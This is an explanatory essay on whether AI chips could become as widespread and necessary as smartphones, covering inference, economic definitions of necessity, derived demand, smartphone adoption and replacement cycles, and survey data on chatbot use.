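# Could AI chips become as common and as necessary as smartphones, and what would that do to chip demand?

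## What would it mean for AI chips to become a necessity?

AI chips, or AI accelerators, are processors that quickly do the arithmetic artificial-intelligence models require. The powerful ones run chatbots, image generators and other online AI services from data centres, most of which belong to a few large companies. Much smaller ones sit inside phones and laptops. Smartphones went from a novelty to something nearly everyone owns in well under twenty years, and some people in the AI industry expect AI chips to follow. Whether they could depends partly on whether people come to rely on AI and partly on how many people each chip can serve. A phone serves one person, but a chip in a data centre can serve a great many, so people can need AI every day without owning any chip that runs it, and the number of people who want AI isn't enough to work out how many chips are needed.

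### What the chips do

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training the model on enormous amounts of text. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of an English word, and AI companies also bill by the token, as Tech Newsday's *AI could be sold like electricity on a usage meter* (2026) explains. To write a reply, the chip combines the user's text with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token. It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds.

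Most of the multiplications within a round do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do them at the same time. Graphics chips (GPUs) already worked this way, which is how Nvidia, which makes them, came to lead the AI chip market. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading AI chips.

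In each round, the chip must also read the weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic for large models. Data-centre operators therefore batch many users' requests together, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. A phone with a single user has no other users' requests to batch.

The AI chip in a phone is a neural processing unit, or NPU. It does the same kind of arithmetic as a data-centre accelerator but has little else in common with it. The accelerator's price and power figures below come from Epoch AI.

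| | NPU in a phone | Data-centre accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Price | None of its own; it is one part of the phone's main chip | $34,000 for Nvidia's H100 at its release in 2022 |
| Power | A few watts at most | Around 1,000 watts at full load |
| Memory | Shares the phone's DRAM, commonly 4 to 16 gigabytes | Its own HBM, 80 gigabytes on the H100 and more on later chips |
| Users at one time | One | Many |

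DRAM is the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM that passes data to the processor much faster, and Epoch AI describes it as the most expensive component of an AI chip. Power matters as much as price, because a phone battery holds roughly 15 to 20 watt-hours, enough to run a 1,000-watt chip for about a minute.

Chip counts are hard to compare because chips differ so much in computing power. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, and that the later chip did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, so one 2022 chip did the work of about a hundred from 2016. Analysts therefore often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of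 chips. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100s. The measure is based on rated specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. It leaves out memory speed, which is very important for inference.

How much inference a person uses depends on what they ask for. An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, because it carries out a task over many steps, and at each step it reads what it has found so far and writes more. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, Brockman describes a colleague organising an event who had an agent ask the guests about their diets and draw up the seating chart. A table published with the interview lists 10 to 20 million users of agents and a billion users of ChatGPT. If the rest of that billion took up agents, demand for chips could rise steeply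 even with no new users.

### Three tests of a necessity

Economists define a necessity narrowly, by how the quantity people buy changes with their income. LibreTexts' *The income elasticity of demand*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines income elasticity as the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in their income. A good is a necessity if its income elasticity is between zero and one, and a luxury if it is one or more. If a household's income rises by 10 per cent and it buys 4 per cent more food, the elasticity is 0.4, and food takes a smaller share of the budget than before. According to the chapter, empirical research has found elasticities below one for food and fuel and slightly above one for durable goods.

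An exercise in the same chapter gives smartphones a hypothetical income elasticity of 2.0, so that 15 per cent more income brings 30 per cent more demand. By the chapter's definition, that would make the smartphone a luxury, but few people who use one to bank and find work would agree. Richer people tend to buy a product first while it is still spreading, so its measured elasticity is high even if it later becomes a necessity. The income test is also harder to apply to AI because many people use chatbots for free, and a rise in income may not change how much they use them. The test works better on paid subscriptions or on spending per token.

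Near-universal use is a simpler test. No standard threshold exists, but nine in ten adults, with a rate among the poorest that is not much lower, seems fair. The test should count use rather than ownership, because people who buy a new phone get an NPU with it whether or not they ever run an AI model on it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman says that ChatGPT has a billion users, a little over a tenth of the world's population, and that perhaps a third of Americans use it every week. Those shares are very large for one product but still far below nine in ten.

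A widely used product is a necessity only if there is a real penalty for going without it. Free plastic shopping bags were a convenience that nearly everyone used, and the places that banned them carried on much as before. Adam Smith gave the classic example of a necessity in *The Wealth of Nations*, in a passage that *Adam Smith's Linen Shirt* (Pollock, 2011) reprints. He supposed that the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in his day a respectable labourer "would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt", because lacking one signalled disgraceful poverty. The penalty in Smith's example was shame, but for a phone or an AI service it is more likely to be practical, such as being unable to apply for a job or taking twice as long as a competitor to do the same work.

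To measure the penalty for going without a product, one would compare users and non-users with similar incomes and see what the non-users lose. Another measure is price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one per cent. It is small when people would suffer without the product, because they keep buying it when the price rises. In Smith's example, the labourer needed the shirt because other labourers had one. Wide adoption can therefore create the penalty, so a product may be widely used some years before people are harmed by not having it.

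### Derived demand

All three tests apply to things that people want for their own sake. Hardly anyone wants a data-centre accelerator that way. People want answers, translations or finished work, and companies buy chips to sell those. Economists call this derived demand. Alfred Marshall explained it with bread in *Principles of Economics* (1890), the textbook that made the idea standard. Bread satisfies a want directly, while flour mills and ovens satisfy it only by helping to make bread, so the demand for them derives from the demand for bread.

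Marshall also worked out that the price a producer will offer for an input equals what buyers will pay for a given amount of the final product, minus the cost of the other inputs needed to make it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI subscription costs $20 a month and that electricity, buildings and staff take up $9 of it. At most $11 a month is left for chips. If a hundred subscribers share one chip, it can earn $1,100 a month, and a $34,000 chip pays for itself in about two and a half years. With one subscriber per chip, it would take more than 250 years, even if the other costs stayed the same. The payback time therefore depends heavily on how many users share each chip.

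In a footnote, Marshall used a different example, a knife, which always needs one blade and one handle, so demand for handles follows demand for knives one for one. The same is true of phones and their main chips, since each phone has one. A data-centre service is closer to the flour mill, where the owner decides how many customers one machine will serve.

Marshall also gave four conditions under which a shortage can drive the price of an input very high: producers have no good substitute for it, buyers of the final product would rather pay much more than go without, the input makes up only a small part of the total cost, and the other inputs get cheaper when production falls. If AI became a necessity, the condition about buyers would hold. The condition about cost fits a phone's NPU far better than a data-centre accelerator. Epoch AI found that chips and the computing time to run them make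 up 54 to 62 per cent of all spending at the leading AI companies that publish a breakdown, so a rise in chip prices directly raises the cost of the service.

People can need something without owning the equipment that produces it, as they do with electricity. In rich countries, electricity passes all three tests: spending on it rises more slowly than income, practically every household uses it, and a household that loses it is in trouble within hours. Yet apart from some solar panels and back-up generators, households own nothing that produces it. Power companies build enough stations to meet the highest demand they expect at any one moment. That is far less than the demand if every appliance in the country ran at once, because people switch things on at different times.

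### Three ways for everyone to have AI

Universal dependence on AI could therefore require very different numbers of chips. If every device had its own AI chip, the number of chips would follow the number of phones, laptops and other gadgets, as with Marshall's knife handles, and most of the chips would be idle most of the time. But a device can also connect to AI that runs elsewhere. Salian's *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce ‘the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History’*, Nvidia's own report of a joint television interview with OpenAI, quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as promising to connect intelligence "to every application, to every use case, to every device". His words may suggest a chip in every device, but he was announcing data centres that day.

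Another possibility is that everyone shares data-centre chips. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that intelligence would be "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would buy from his company on a meter. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* sharply criticised the prospect of OpenAI as the seller. The number of chips needed would then depend on how many tokens people want in the busiest hour and how many one chip can deliver in that hour. Operators try to maximise utilisation, the share of time each chip spends on useful work.

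These two arrangements can coexist, with a phone handling easy requests on its NPU and sending hard ones elsewhere. They also compete for supplies. Epoch AI points out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, also makes smartphone chips, and that the same companies supply memory for both AI chips and phones.

The most extravagant possibility is a dedicated data-centre chip for each person, and Brockman is its best-known advocate. In a CNBC interview with Altman and Huang in September 2025, he said that the world would eventually need 10 billion GPUs and that everyone should have their own, with AI working even while they slept. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* reported the remarks and objected to the "petawatt-scale" electricity involved. That figure is too high by a factor of fifty or more, though the real load would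 still be enormous. Ten billion GPUs would be more than one for every person alive, and about 500 times the roughly 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI estimates the five largest designers had shipped in total by late 2025.

Brockman sounded different in April 2026, when the journalist Tae Kim asked him in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* whether he still believed in a market of 8 billion GPUs. He called a dedicated GPU for every person "a good baseline" and said the idea was evocative precisely because nobody was on course to build anything close to it. He said one per person "is not in anyone's cards" and talked of 10 million GPUs, or 50 million, perhaps a little more. Fifty million would be roughly one for every 160 people. He did not make clear whether those figures were for OpenAI or the whole industry, or when they would be reached.

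He did not calculate in either interview how much computing a person would use. An agent that works through the night needs a chip, but it does not obviously need the same chip all night, or one that nobody else is using. A dedicated GPU for each person would be justified only if each person ran enough agents to keep it busy.

Brockman has a lot of money at stake in how people think about this. He told a court in May 2026 that his share of OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026). In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the company buys, rents and builds computing power and resells it "at a margin". He also leads OpenAI's construction programme, which had committed about $1.4 trillion by November 2025, when the company's revenue was about $13 billion a year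 (Fortune, 2025). The CNBC interview marked a letter of intent under which Nvidia meant to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI installed millions of Nvidia's GPUs (OpenAI, 2025).

Both of Brockman's statements encourage the belief that the world will always be short of computing power, since the 10 billion figure makes the need look vast and the later admission makes the shortage look permanent. That belief helps OpenAI raise money for data centres, and OpenAI also gains as a customer if chipmakers respond by building more factories. Still, the admission deserves more weight than the 10 billion figure because it concerns what the industry is on course to build, and Brockman, who is in charge of buying OpenAI's computing power, is in a good position to know.

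## How did smartphones become a necessity, and what did that do to chip demand?

Phones that could run programs and open web pages were on sale for years before Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, but few people outside business bought them. Companies sold 122 million smartphones that year, according to figures from the research firm Gartner collected by the University of North Dakota. Nearly two thirds ran Symbian, the operating system on Nokia's smartphones, and fewer than 3 per cent were iPhones. Feature phones, which make calls, send texts and do little else, outsold smartphones by more than eight to one.

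Smartphone sales then grew about twelvefold in nine years. The table gives worldwide sales in millions. The figures up to 2016 come from a second University of North Dakota collection, the 2021 figure from Counterpoint Research's *Global Annual Smartphone Market Grew for the First Time Since 2017* (2022), and the last two from IDC (2026), another firm that tracks the market.

| Year | Smartphones | Feature phones | PCs (with servers until 2011) |
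|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 122 | 1,031 | 271 |
| 2009 | 166 | 1,055 | 306 |
| 2011 | 486 | 1,323 | 365 |
| 2013 | 968 | 838 | 296 |
| 2015 | 1,424 | 486 | 290 |
| 2016 | 1,495 | 396 | 270 |
| 2021 | 1,390 | | |
| 2024 | 1,236 | | |
| 2025 | 1,260 | | |

In 2011 smartphones outsold PCs and tablets combined, by 488 million to 415 million, according to Engadget's *Canalys* (2012). They overtook feature phones in 2013, when they made up 53.6 per cent of all phones sold, according to Gartner (2014). Annual sales peaked at about 1.5 billion between 2016 and 2018, with the exact year varying by count. By 2025, before a memory shortage cut production in 2026, sales were already about 16 per cent below the 2016 figure.

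More people came to own and rely on smartphones even though fewer were sold each year. GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, estimates in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) that 4.4 billion people, or 54 per cent of the world's population, were going online with their own smartphone at the end of 2024. That was 250 million more than a year earlier.

### From gadget to necessity

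Apps made the phone useful for things its maker had not planned. Apple and Google both opened app stores in 2008, and any programmer could then offer a map, a game or a banking service to people who already carried the device. More users attracted more programmers, whose apps attracted more users. Faster mobile networks let people use the apps away from home. By 2024 only 4 per cent of the world's people lived out of range of mobile broadband, according to GSMA.

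Most people could not have paid the full price of an early smartphone at once. Mobile operators often paid part of it and recovered the money through the monthly bill, usually over two years. *World Smartphone Shipments Jump 39% Year Over Year* (The Next Web, February 2010) credited falling prices and growing subsidies with spreading smartphones "from the executive down to the young student". Huawei and ZTE more than tripled their smartphone sales in 2011, mostly through contracts with Chinese operators, according to Counterpoint Research's *Recap of the smartphone market in 2011*.

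Google let manufacturers use Android without a licence fee, which helped them sell cheap models. Anshul Gupta, an analyst at Gartner, told Tech Monitor in early 2014 that prices had fallen significantly over the previous 18 months and that buyers in emerging markets were driving sales. Ten years later, the median entry-level smartphone in Sub-Saharan Africa cost about $39, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. That was still 26 per cent of monthly GDP per person.

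All this explains why people wanted smartphones and could afford them. Smartphones became hard to do without when organisations began to assume that customers had one, much as Adam Smith's labourer needed a linen shirt because everyone else had one. Banks closed branches and asked customers to approve payments in an app. Concert halls and airlines sent tickets as a code on a screen, and websites checked who was logging in by sending a message to the customer's phone. These changes saved money because most customers already had a phone, but they made life harder for people without one.

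TelecomTV's *Mobile usage gap remains stubbornly wide as 5G advances* quotes a statement that people now mostly reach health care, education, shopping and banking online, and that billions of them do so mainly by phone. The telecoms industry has an interest in promoting that view, but independent figures are consistent with it. The World Bank's Global Findex survey found that about 70 per cent of the world's population uses the internet, almost all of them on a smartphone, according to Dinero's *The expansion of mobile phone use is driving connectivity*. In the United States, where home broadband is common, Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 16 per cent of adults have a smartphone but no home broadband subscription. If they lose the phone, they also lose their internet connection at home. These figures show how many people have no ready substitute for a phone, but they don't measure how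 much worse off a person without one is than a similar person with one.

Pew's survey also allows a rough check on the other two tests of a necessity. In 2011, 35 per cent of American adults owned a smartphone. By 2026, 91 per cent did, including 80 per cent of those with household incomes below $30,000 and 98 per cent of those above $100,000. The United States just passes the test of nine in ten adults, although an 18-point gap remains between the poorer and richer groups. Suppose that typical incomes in the two groups are $20,000 and $150,000. The richer group then has 7.5 times the income but is only about 1.2 times as likely to own a smartphone, which gives an income elasticity of ownership of about 0.1, compared with the 2.0 assumed in the previous section's textbook exercise. The elasticity of spending must be higher, because richer people buy more expensive phones. Still, Americans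 clearly no longer treat having a smartphone as a luxury.

Smartphone ownership is lower in much of the world. VentureBeat's *Pew* (2019) reported that the median ownership rate in 2018 was 76 per cent of adults in the advanced economies that Pew surveyed and 45 per cent in nine emerging ones. The rate in the emerging economies had been about 27 per cent three years earlier. Brazil's rate had quadrupled to 60 per cent, while India's was still 24 per cent. In Africa, 24 per cent of the population owned a smartphone in 2024, according to TelecomLead.

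Poor coverage is only a minor reason that people don't use mobile internet. GSMA counts 3.1 billion people who live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it on a device of their own. Two thirds of them own no phone, and about a billion have one but use it only for calls and texts. Across the poorer countries GSMA surveyed, the most common reason people gave for staying offline was cost, mainly that of the device. Smartphones are a necessity in rich countries and in many cities elsewhere, but they are far from universal, and the people without them are mostly poor.

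### The Bass model

Economists and marketing researchers often describe the spread of a product with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey it and its many descendants. Bass divided buyers into innovators, who adopt a product on their own initiative or because of advertising, and imitators, who adopt it because others have. In each period,

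new adopters = (p + qF)(1 − F)

F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted, so 1 − F is the share still to come. The coefficient p measures the pull of innovation, which stays the same, and q measures the pull of imitation, which grows with F. The result is also a share of the eventual market, so multiplying it by the market's size gives a number of people. Growth is slow at first because there are almost no adopters to imitate. It is fastest about halfway, when there are many adopters and many people left to imitate them, and then slows as fewer people remain.

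In *Diffusion of Innovation In Competitive Markets*, Gündüç (2021) fitted the model to iPhones and Android phones in use from the first quarter of 2009 to early 2017. The best fit had p = 0.00115 and q = 0.209 per quarter, with an eventual market of 2.21 billion. When half the market has adopted, the formula gives (0.00115 + 0.209 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.053, so 5.3 per cent of the 2.21 billion, or 117 million people, become new users in a quarter. The same calculation at other stages gives the following.

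| Share of the eventual market reached | Approximate date | New users per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | start of 2009 | 3 million |
| 10% | mid-2012 | 44 million |
| 50% | early 2015 | 117 million |
| 90% | late 2017 | 42 million |
| 99% | 2020 | 5 million |

Smartphones spread almost entirely through imitation. At 10 per cent adoption, the imitation term, qF, is already about eighteen times as large as the innovation term, p. Gündüç concludes that people's contact with one another, including on social media, mattered far more than advertising. When she fitted Android and the iPhone separately, Android's innovation coefficient was zero, while the iPhone had a considerable number of buyers who wanted it as soon as it appeared. She also found that each system's success helped the other's sales.

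But the conclusion about imitation is less certain than the numbers make it look, because phones became much cheaper in the same years and the basic model leaves out price. If a person bought a phone in 2013 because the price had dropped below $100, the model would count that sale as imitation. Langrené and colleagues describe a later version by Bass and others that multiplies the adoption rate by a term for changes in price. That version would be a fairer test.

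The forecast was also badly wrong. It assumed a fixed market of 2.21 billion users, with growth nearly over soon after 2017, but about twice that many people had smartphones at the end of 2024. Gündüç anticipated the problem because industry forecasts were already higher, and she tried three versions in which the market itself grows. In one it approached a limit of 3.9 billion, in another a limit of 2.5 billion, and in the third it grew by about 8 per cent a year forever. The version with endless growth agreed best with forecasts up to 2020, though she calls it unrealistic in the long run. The growing markets did better in statistical tests, but all four versions accounted for more than 99.8 per cent of the variation in the data. Even with eight years of very good data, it was impossible to tell whether the market would stop at 2 billion, at 4 billion or not at all. Anyone who fits a similar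 curve to the first few years of AI use will have the same difficulty.

### Why sales levelled off

The Bass model in its basic form counts each person's first purchase and ignores the next one. For a phone, which wears out or falls behind, the later purchases eventually matter more. A simple formula covers both:

yearly sales = net new users + installed base ÷ years of use

The installed base is the number of phones in use. If people keep a phone for four years, about a quarter of them buy a replacement each year. With 4.5 billion phones in use, each kept for 3.6 years, replacements alone come to 1.25 billion a year.

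Much of the demand for smartphones in 2010 still came from new users. The research firm Berg Insight estimated that companies shipped 295 million smartphones that year and that the number of users rose by 38 per cent to 470 million, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Smartphone Shipments Up 74 Per cent in 2010* (2011). About 130 million of the phones shipped, or 44 per cent, therefore went to new users. The other 165 million replaced phones among the 340 million already in use, which implies that people kept a phone for about two years.

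By 2025 most smartphone sales were replacements. TechInsights' *Narrative* puts the installed base at 4.7 billion phones, up 2 per cent, or about 90 million, from the year before. Counterpoint estimated that people replaced a phone after nearly four years, according to VietNamNet's *Apple and Samsung dominate long game of smartphone market*. At four years per phone, owners would buy 1.18 billion replacements a year. Adding the 90 million gives 1.27 billion, close to the 1.26 billion that IDC counted. New users accounted for only about 7 per cent of sales. The replacement time is the least certain figure in this calculation. TechInsights' *Global Smartphone Replacement Rate / Cycle Forecast by 88 Countries* puts the share of smartphones replaced in 2024 at 23.7 per cent, which implies 4.2 years and would lower the total to about 1.21 billion.

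The formula also explains how unit sales could fall while more people came to depend on phones. With 4.6 billion phones in use, replacements come to 1.53 billion a year if each phone lasts three years and 1.15 billion if it lasts four, a drop of a quarter even though nobody has given up a phone. Phones did stay in use longer, partly because each new model improved less on the last and partly because more old phones were resold.

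### What phones did for chip factories

Each smartphone has memory, radio and power chips, and one main processor, a single piece of silicon that combines the general-purpose processor, the graphics and, in newer models, the NPU. Demand for main processors therefore followed phone sales almost one for one. In 2007 people bought more than two PCs for every smartphone. By 2016 they bought more than five smartphones for every PC. Most phone makers did not own a factory that could make the processor.

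Much of that work went to TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. A leading-edge chip factory costs well over ten billion dollars, and most of the cost is the same whether it is busy or idle. If a factory costs $15 billion and makes 100 million phone processors a year for five years, it adds $30 to the cost of each processor. With half the orders, it adds $60. Phone makers released new models every year and wanted a better processor for each, so TSMC could build a new generation of factory with a good idea of whose orders would fill it. Apple moved the iPhone's main processor to TSMC in 2014 and became its largest customer. Smartphone chips brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in 2019 and 2020.

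Phone processors also suit a new factory because they are small. A new manufacturing process leaves many defects, and one defect in the wrong place can ruin a chip. If defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−A × D), where A is its area and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. If D is 0.2, a phone processor of about one square centimetre has an 82 per cent chance of having no defects, while a chip the size of Nvidia's H100, just over eight square centimetres, has a chance of about 20 per cent. Designers can build in spare circuits so that a large chip survives some defects, but the manufacturer still does better to start with small chips and make large ones after the process has matured.

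The largest AI chips used manufacturing processes that had already been used for phone chips. TSMC's 7-nanometre process reached phones in 2018, and Nvidia used it for its A100 data-centre accelerator in 2020. The "7-nanometre" label names a generation of manufacturing technology and doesn't measure anything on the chip. The next generation, 5-nanometre, reached phones in 2020, and Nvidia used a version of it for the H100 in 2022. By then, phone buyers had paid for much of the work of learning to manufacture these chips. Other products could also have provided the money, as PC and server chips did for Intel's advanced factories. But Nvidia had no factories of its own, and without phones the ones it used would probably have come later or cost it more.

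Once unit sales stopped growing, phone makers tried to sell more expensive phones. IDC reports that Apple and Samsung both reached record average selling prices at the end of 2025. Their shipments grew by 6.3 and 7.9 per cent that year, while the whole market grew by 1.9 per cent. An expensive phone usually has a larger and newer processor, so TSMC and the chip designers can earn more from the same number of phones. TechInsights' *Smartphone Apps Processor Market Share Model Q4 2025* (2026) predicts that the market will depend increasingly on top models and on processors with built-in AI accelerators, but its figures don't yet show much of a gain. In the last quarter of 2025, the number of processors sold and the revenue from them both fell by 2 per cent, so the average processor brought in no more than it had a year earlier.

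### What carries over to AI chips

The replacement formula also applies to data-centre accelerators, where it implies a much sharper fall in sales when growth stops. Suppose that data centres hold 20 million accelerators, keep each for five years and double the total in a year. They buy 24 million that year, 20 million to expand and 4 million to replace old ones. If the total then stays at 40 million, they need only 8 million the next year. Sales fall by two thirds even though nobody uses AI any less. Phone makers avoided such a drop because growth in users slowed over several years while replacement sales were rising. The faster the stock of AI chips is growing before it levels off, the more chip makers' sales will fall.

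Phones are harder to share than AI chips. GSMA estimates that 710 million people go online using someone else's phone, and it considers this a poor substitute for owning one because their access is temporary or intermittent. A phone holds its owner's messages, bank account and identity, and it is useful largely because the owner always has it with them. It has to be available whenever they want it, so it is idle most of the time. A phone battery that lasts a day supplies less than one watt on average, and the screen and radio use much of that. A data-centre accelerator can serve many people remotely, so universal use of AI could need far fewer accelerators than there are phones.

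The other difference works in the opposite direction, because AI use has no natural limit like the one on phone ownership. One phone is enough for most people, so once everyone has one, demand cannot rise much above the rate at which phones wear out. But someone who now asks a chatbot three questions a day may later have several AI agents working all night.

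## Are people coming to depend on AI, or on devices with AI chips in them?

Most people who use AI ask a chatbot questions, and hardly anyone has AI agents working all night yet. In September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that its Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026).

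The two totals overlap because many people use more than one chatbot. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* cites figures from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, showing that Americans who installed Anthropic's chatbot Claude in early 2026 spent only 5 per cent less time on ChatGPT the following month.

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half to reach a billion (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). But Facebook started in 2004, when far fewer people were online. Most ChatGPT users already had a phone, and they could try the service for free. ChatGPT's rapid spread is therefore weaker evidence of need than the spread of smartphones, which cost buyers hundreds of dollars.

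### Who uses AI, and how often

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the best comparison between countries. It estimates that 17.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 per cent in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate, 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 per cent. No country came close to the 90 per cent suggested earlier as the threshold for near-universal use.

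Microsoft estimates generative AI use from anonymous data collected by its own software, adjusting for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. The data is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so the estimates there are less certain.

Estimates of AI use in the United States vary widely. Microsoft puts it at 31.3 per cent of working-age people. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 49 per cent use chatbots. Pew's figure is higher than Microsoft's partly because it includes people who use a chatbot only occasionally. PYMNTS reports 54 per cent of adults in January, up ten points in a month. That would mean more than 25 million new users, so much of the increase probably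 came from the survey itself.

Pew Research Center also asked how often people use chatbots and reports daily use by age in *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily*.

| US adults, February 2026 | Use a chatbot at all | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 24% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 7% |
| Lower income | 41% | |
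| Middle income | 49% | |
| Upper income | 66% | |

Half of the people who use chatbots don't use them every day. Only 4 per cent of U.S. adults use them "almost constantly", and another 12 per cent use them several times a day, according to Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*. By comparison, nine in ten U.S. adults own a smartphone.

Most people who don't use chatbots choose not to, whereas people without smartphones mostly can't afford one. Six in ten people who don't use chatbots gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited privacy or accuracy, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how to use them. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year, while 16 per cent thought it somewhat likely and 5 per cent highly likely. If everyone in those last two groups started, and no current user stopped, use would rise from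 49 to about 60 per cent.

Some people use AI without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 per cent of adults read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10 per cent weren't sure whether they had. Data-centre chips generate these summaries whether or not the person searching wanted one. Demand for chips can therefore grow through products that people already use, even if those who dislike chatbots never change their minds.

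### The income test

Upper-income Americans are 1.6 times as likely to use a chatbot as lower-income Americans. If their typical incomes differ by a factor of six, the income elasticity of chatbot use is about 0.27, which makes chatbots a necessity by the textbook definition. A similar calculation for smartphone ownership gave 0.1, so chatbot use depends more on income. But most people use chatbots for free, so the low elasticity is weak evidence that they need them.

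Income explains only part of the difference between countries. The United States ranks 21st in Microsoft's table, well behind Spain, where incomes are much lower and 44.2 per cent of working-age people use AI. The larger divide is between the Global North, mostly rich countries, where 27.5 per cent use AI, and the Global South, where 15.4 per cent do. About 90 per cent of people in the North have internet access, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives the share of people online who use AI, roughly 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. This reduces the gap from 12 points to about 7.

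Microsoft and OpenAI differ on whether poorer countries are catching up in AI use. In Microsoft's data, the gap between the Global North and South widened from 9.8 to 12.1 points in less than a year, and use grew slightly faster in the North even in relative terms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that since July 2023 ChatGPT use has grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that parts of Latin America, Africa and Oceania rose in its ranking of countries by messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. However, fast relative growth is easy from a very low base, and OpenAI counts only its own product. Microsoft's figures cover the whole market but end in March. AI use in poor countries is growing but is still far below use in rich ones.

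ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, roughly one in twelve of its weekly users, according to Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. He notes that OpenAI reported 50 million in February, but that figure left out business plans, which had 9 million paying users according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The total therefore rose some 70 per cent, from about 59 million to 100 million, while weekly users grew by about a third, so the paying share went up from about 6.5 to 8.3 per cent. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the new total divides between individuals and businesses, so nobody outside the company can apply the income test to spending on subscriptions.

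### What happens when people lose access

People can still open a bank account, board a flight or see a doctor without ever using a chatbot. Any penalty for going without AI is likely to appear first at work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 38 per cent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. Three in ten adults, or about six in ten chatbot users, said chatbots help their productivity, while 5 per cent of adults said chatbots hurt it. These figures are self-reported, and they don't measure whether people would struggle without chatbots.

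People seem to use ChatGPT more the longer they have it. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, people sent 50 per cent more messages a day than in their first four weeks and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample excluded anyone who sent no messages in those first four weeks. The increase is consistent with people building ChatGPT into their routines, but it doesn't show what they would do without it.

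In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of its two most advanced models, and users pleaded for its return. Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports that Mike Krieger, the head of Anthropic Labs and a co-founder of Instagram, joked at an event that the reaction reminded him of the uproar when Instagram removed a photo filter called Gotham. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, warned at the same event that the restrictions could weaken American models' ability to write secure software and push companies towards cheaper Chinese models.

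Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The episode shows that people can become attached to a particular model, but it is a poor test of dependence on AI in general, because users could switch to another company's model the same day. Stamos's worry about Chinese alternatives is based on the assumption that they would.

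Italy provides an older and somewhat cleaner case. Its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023, when there were few good substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet blocks also rose over the same period, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access.

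But in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists studied more than 36,000 programmers and found that less experienced ones produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine work. The models of 2023 were far weaker than those of 2026, so a ban today would probably hurt programmers more, though nobody has measured how much.

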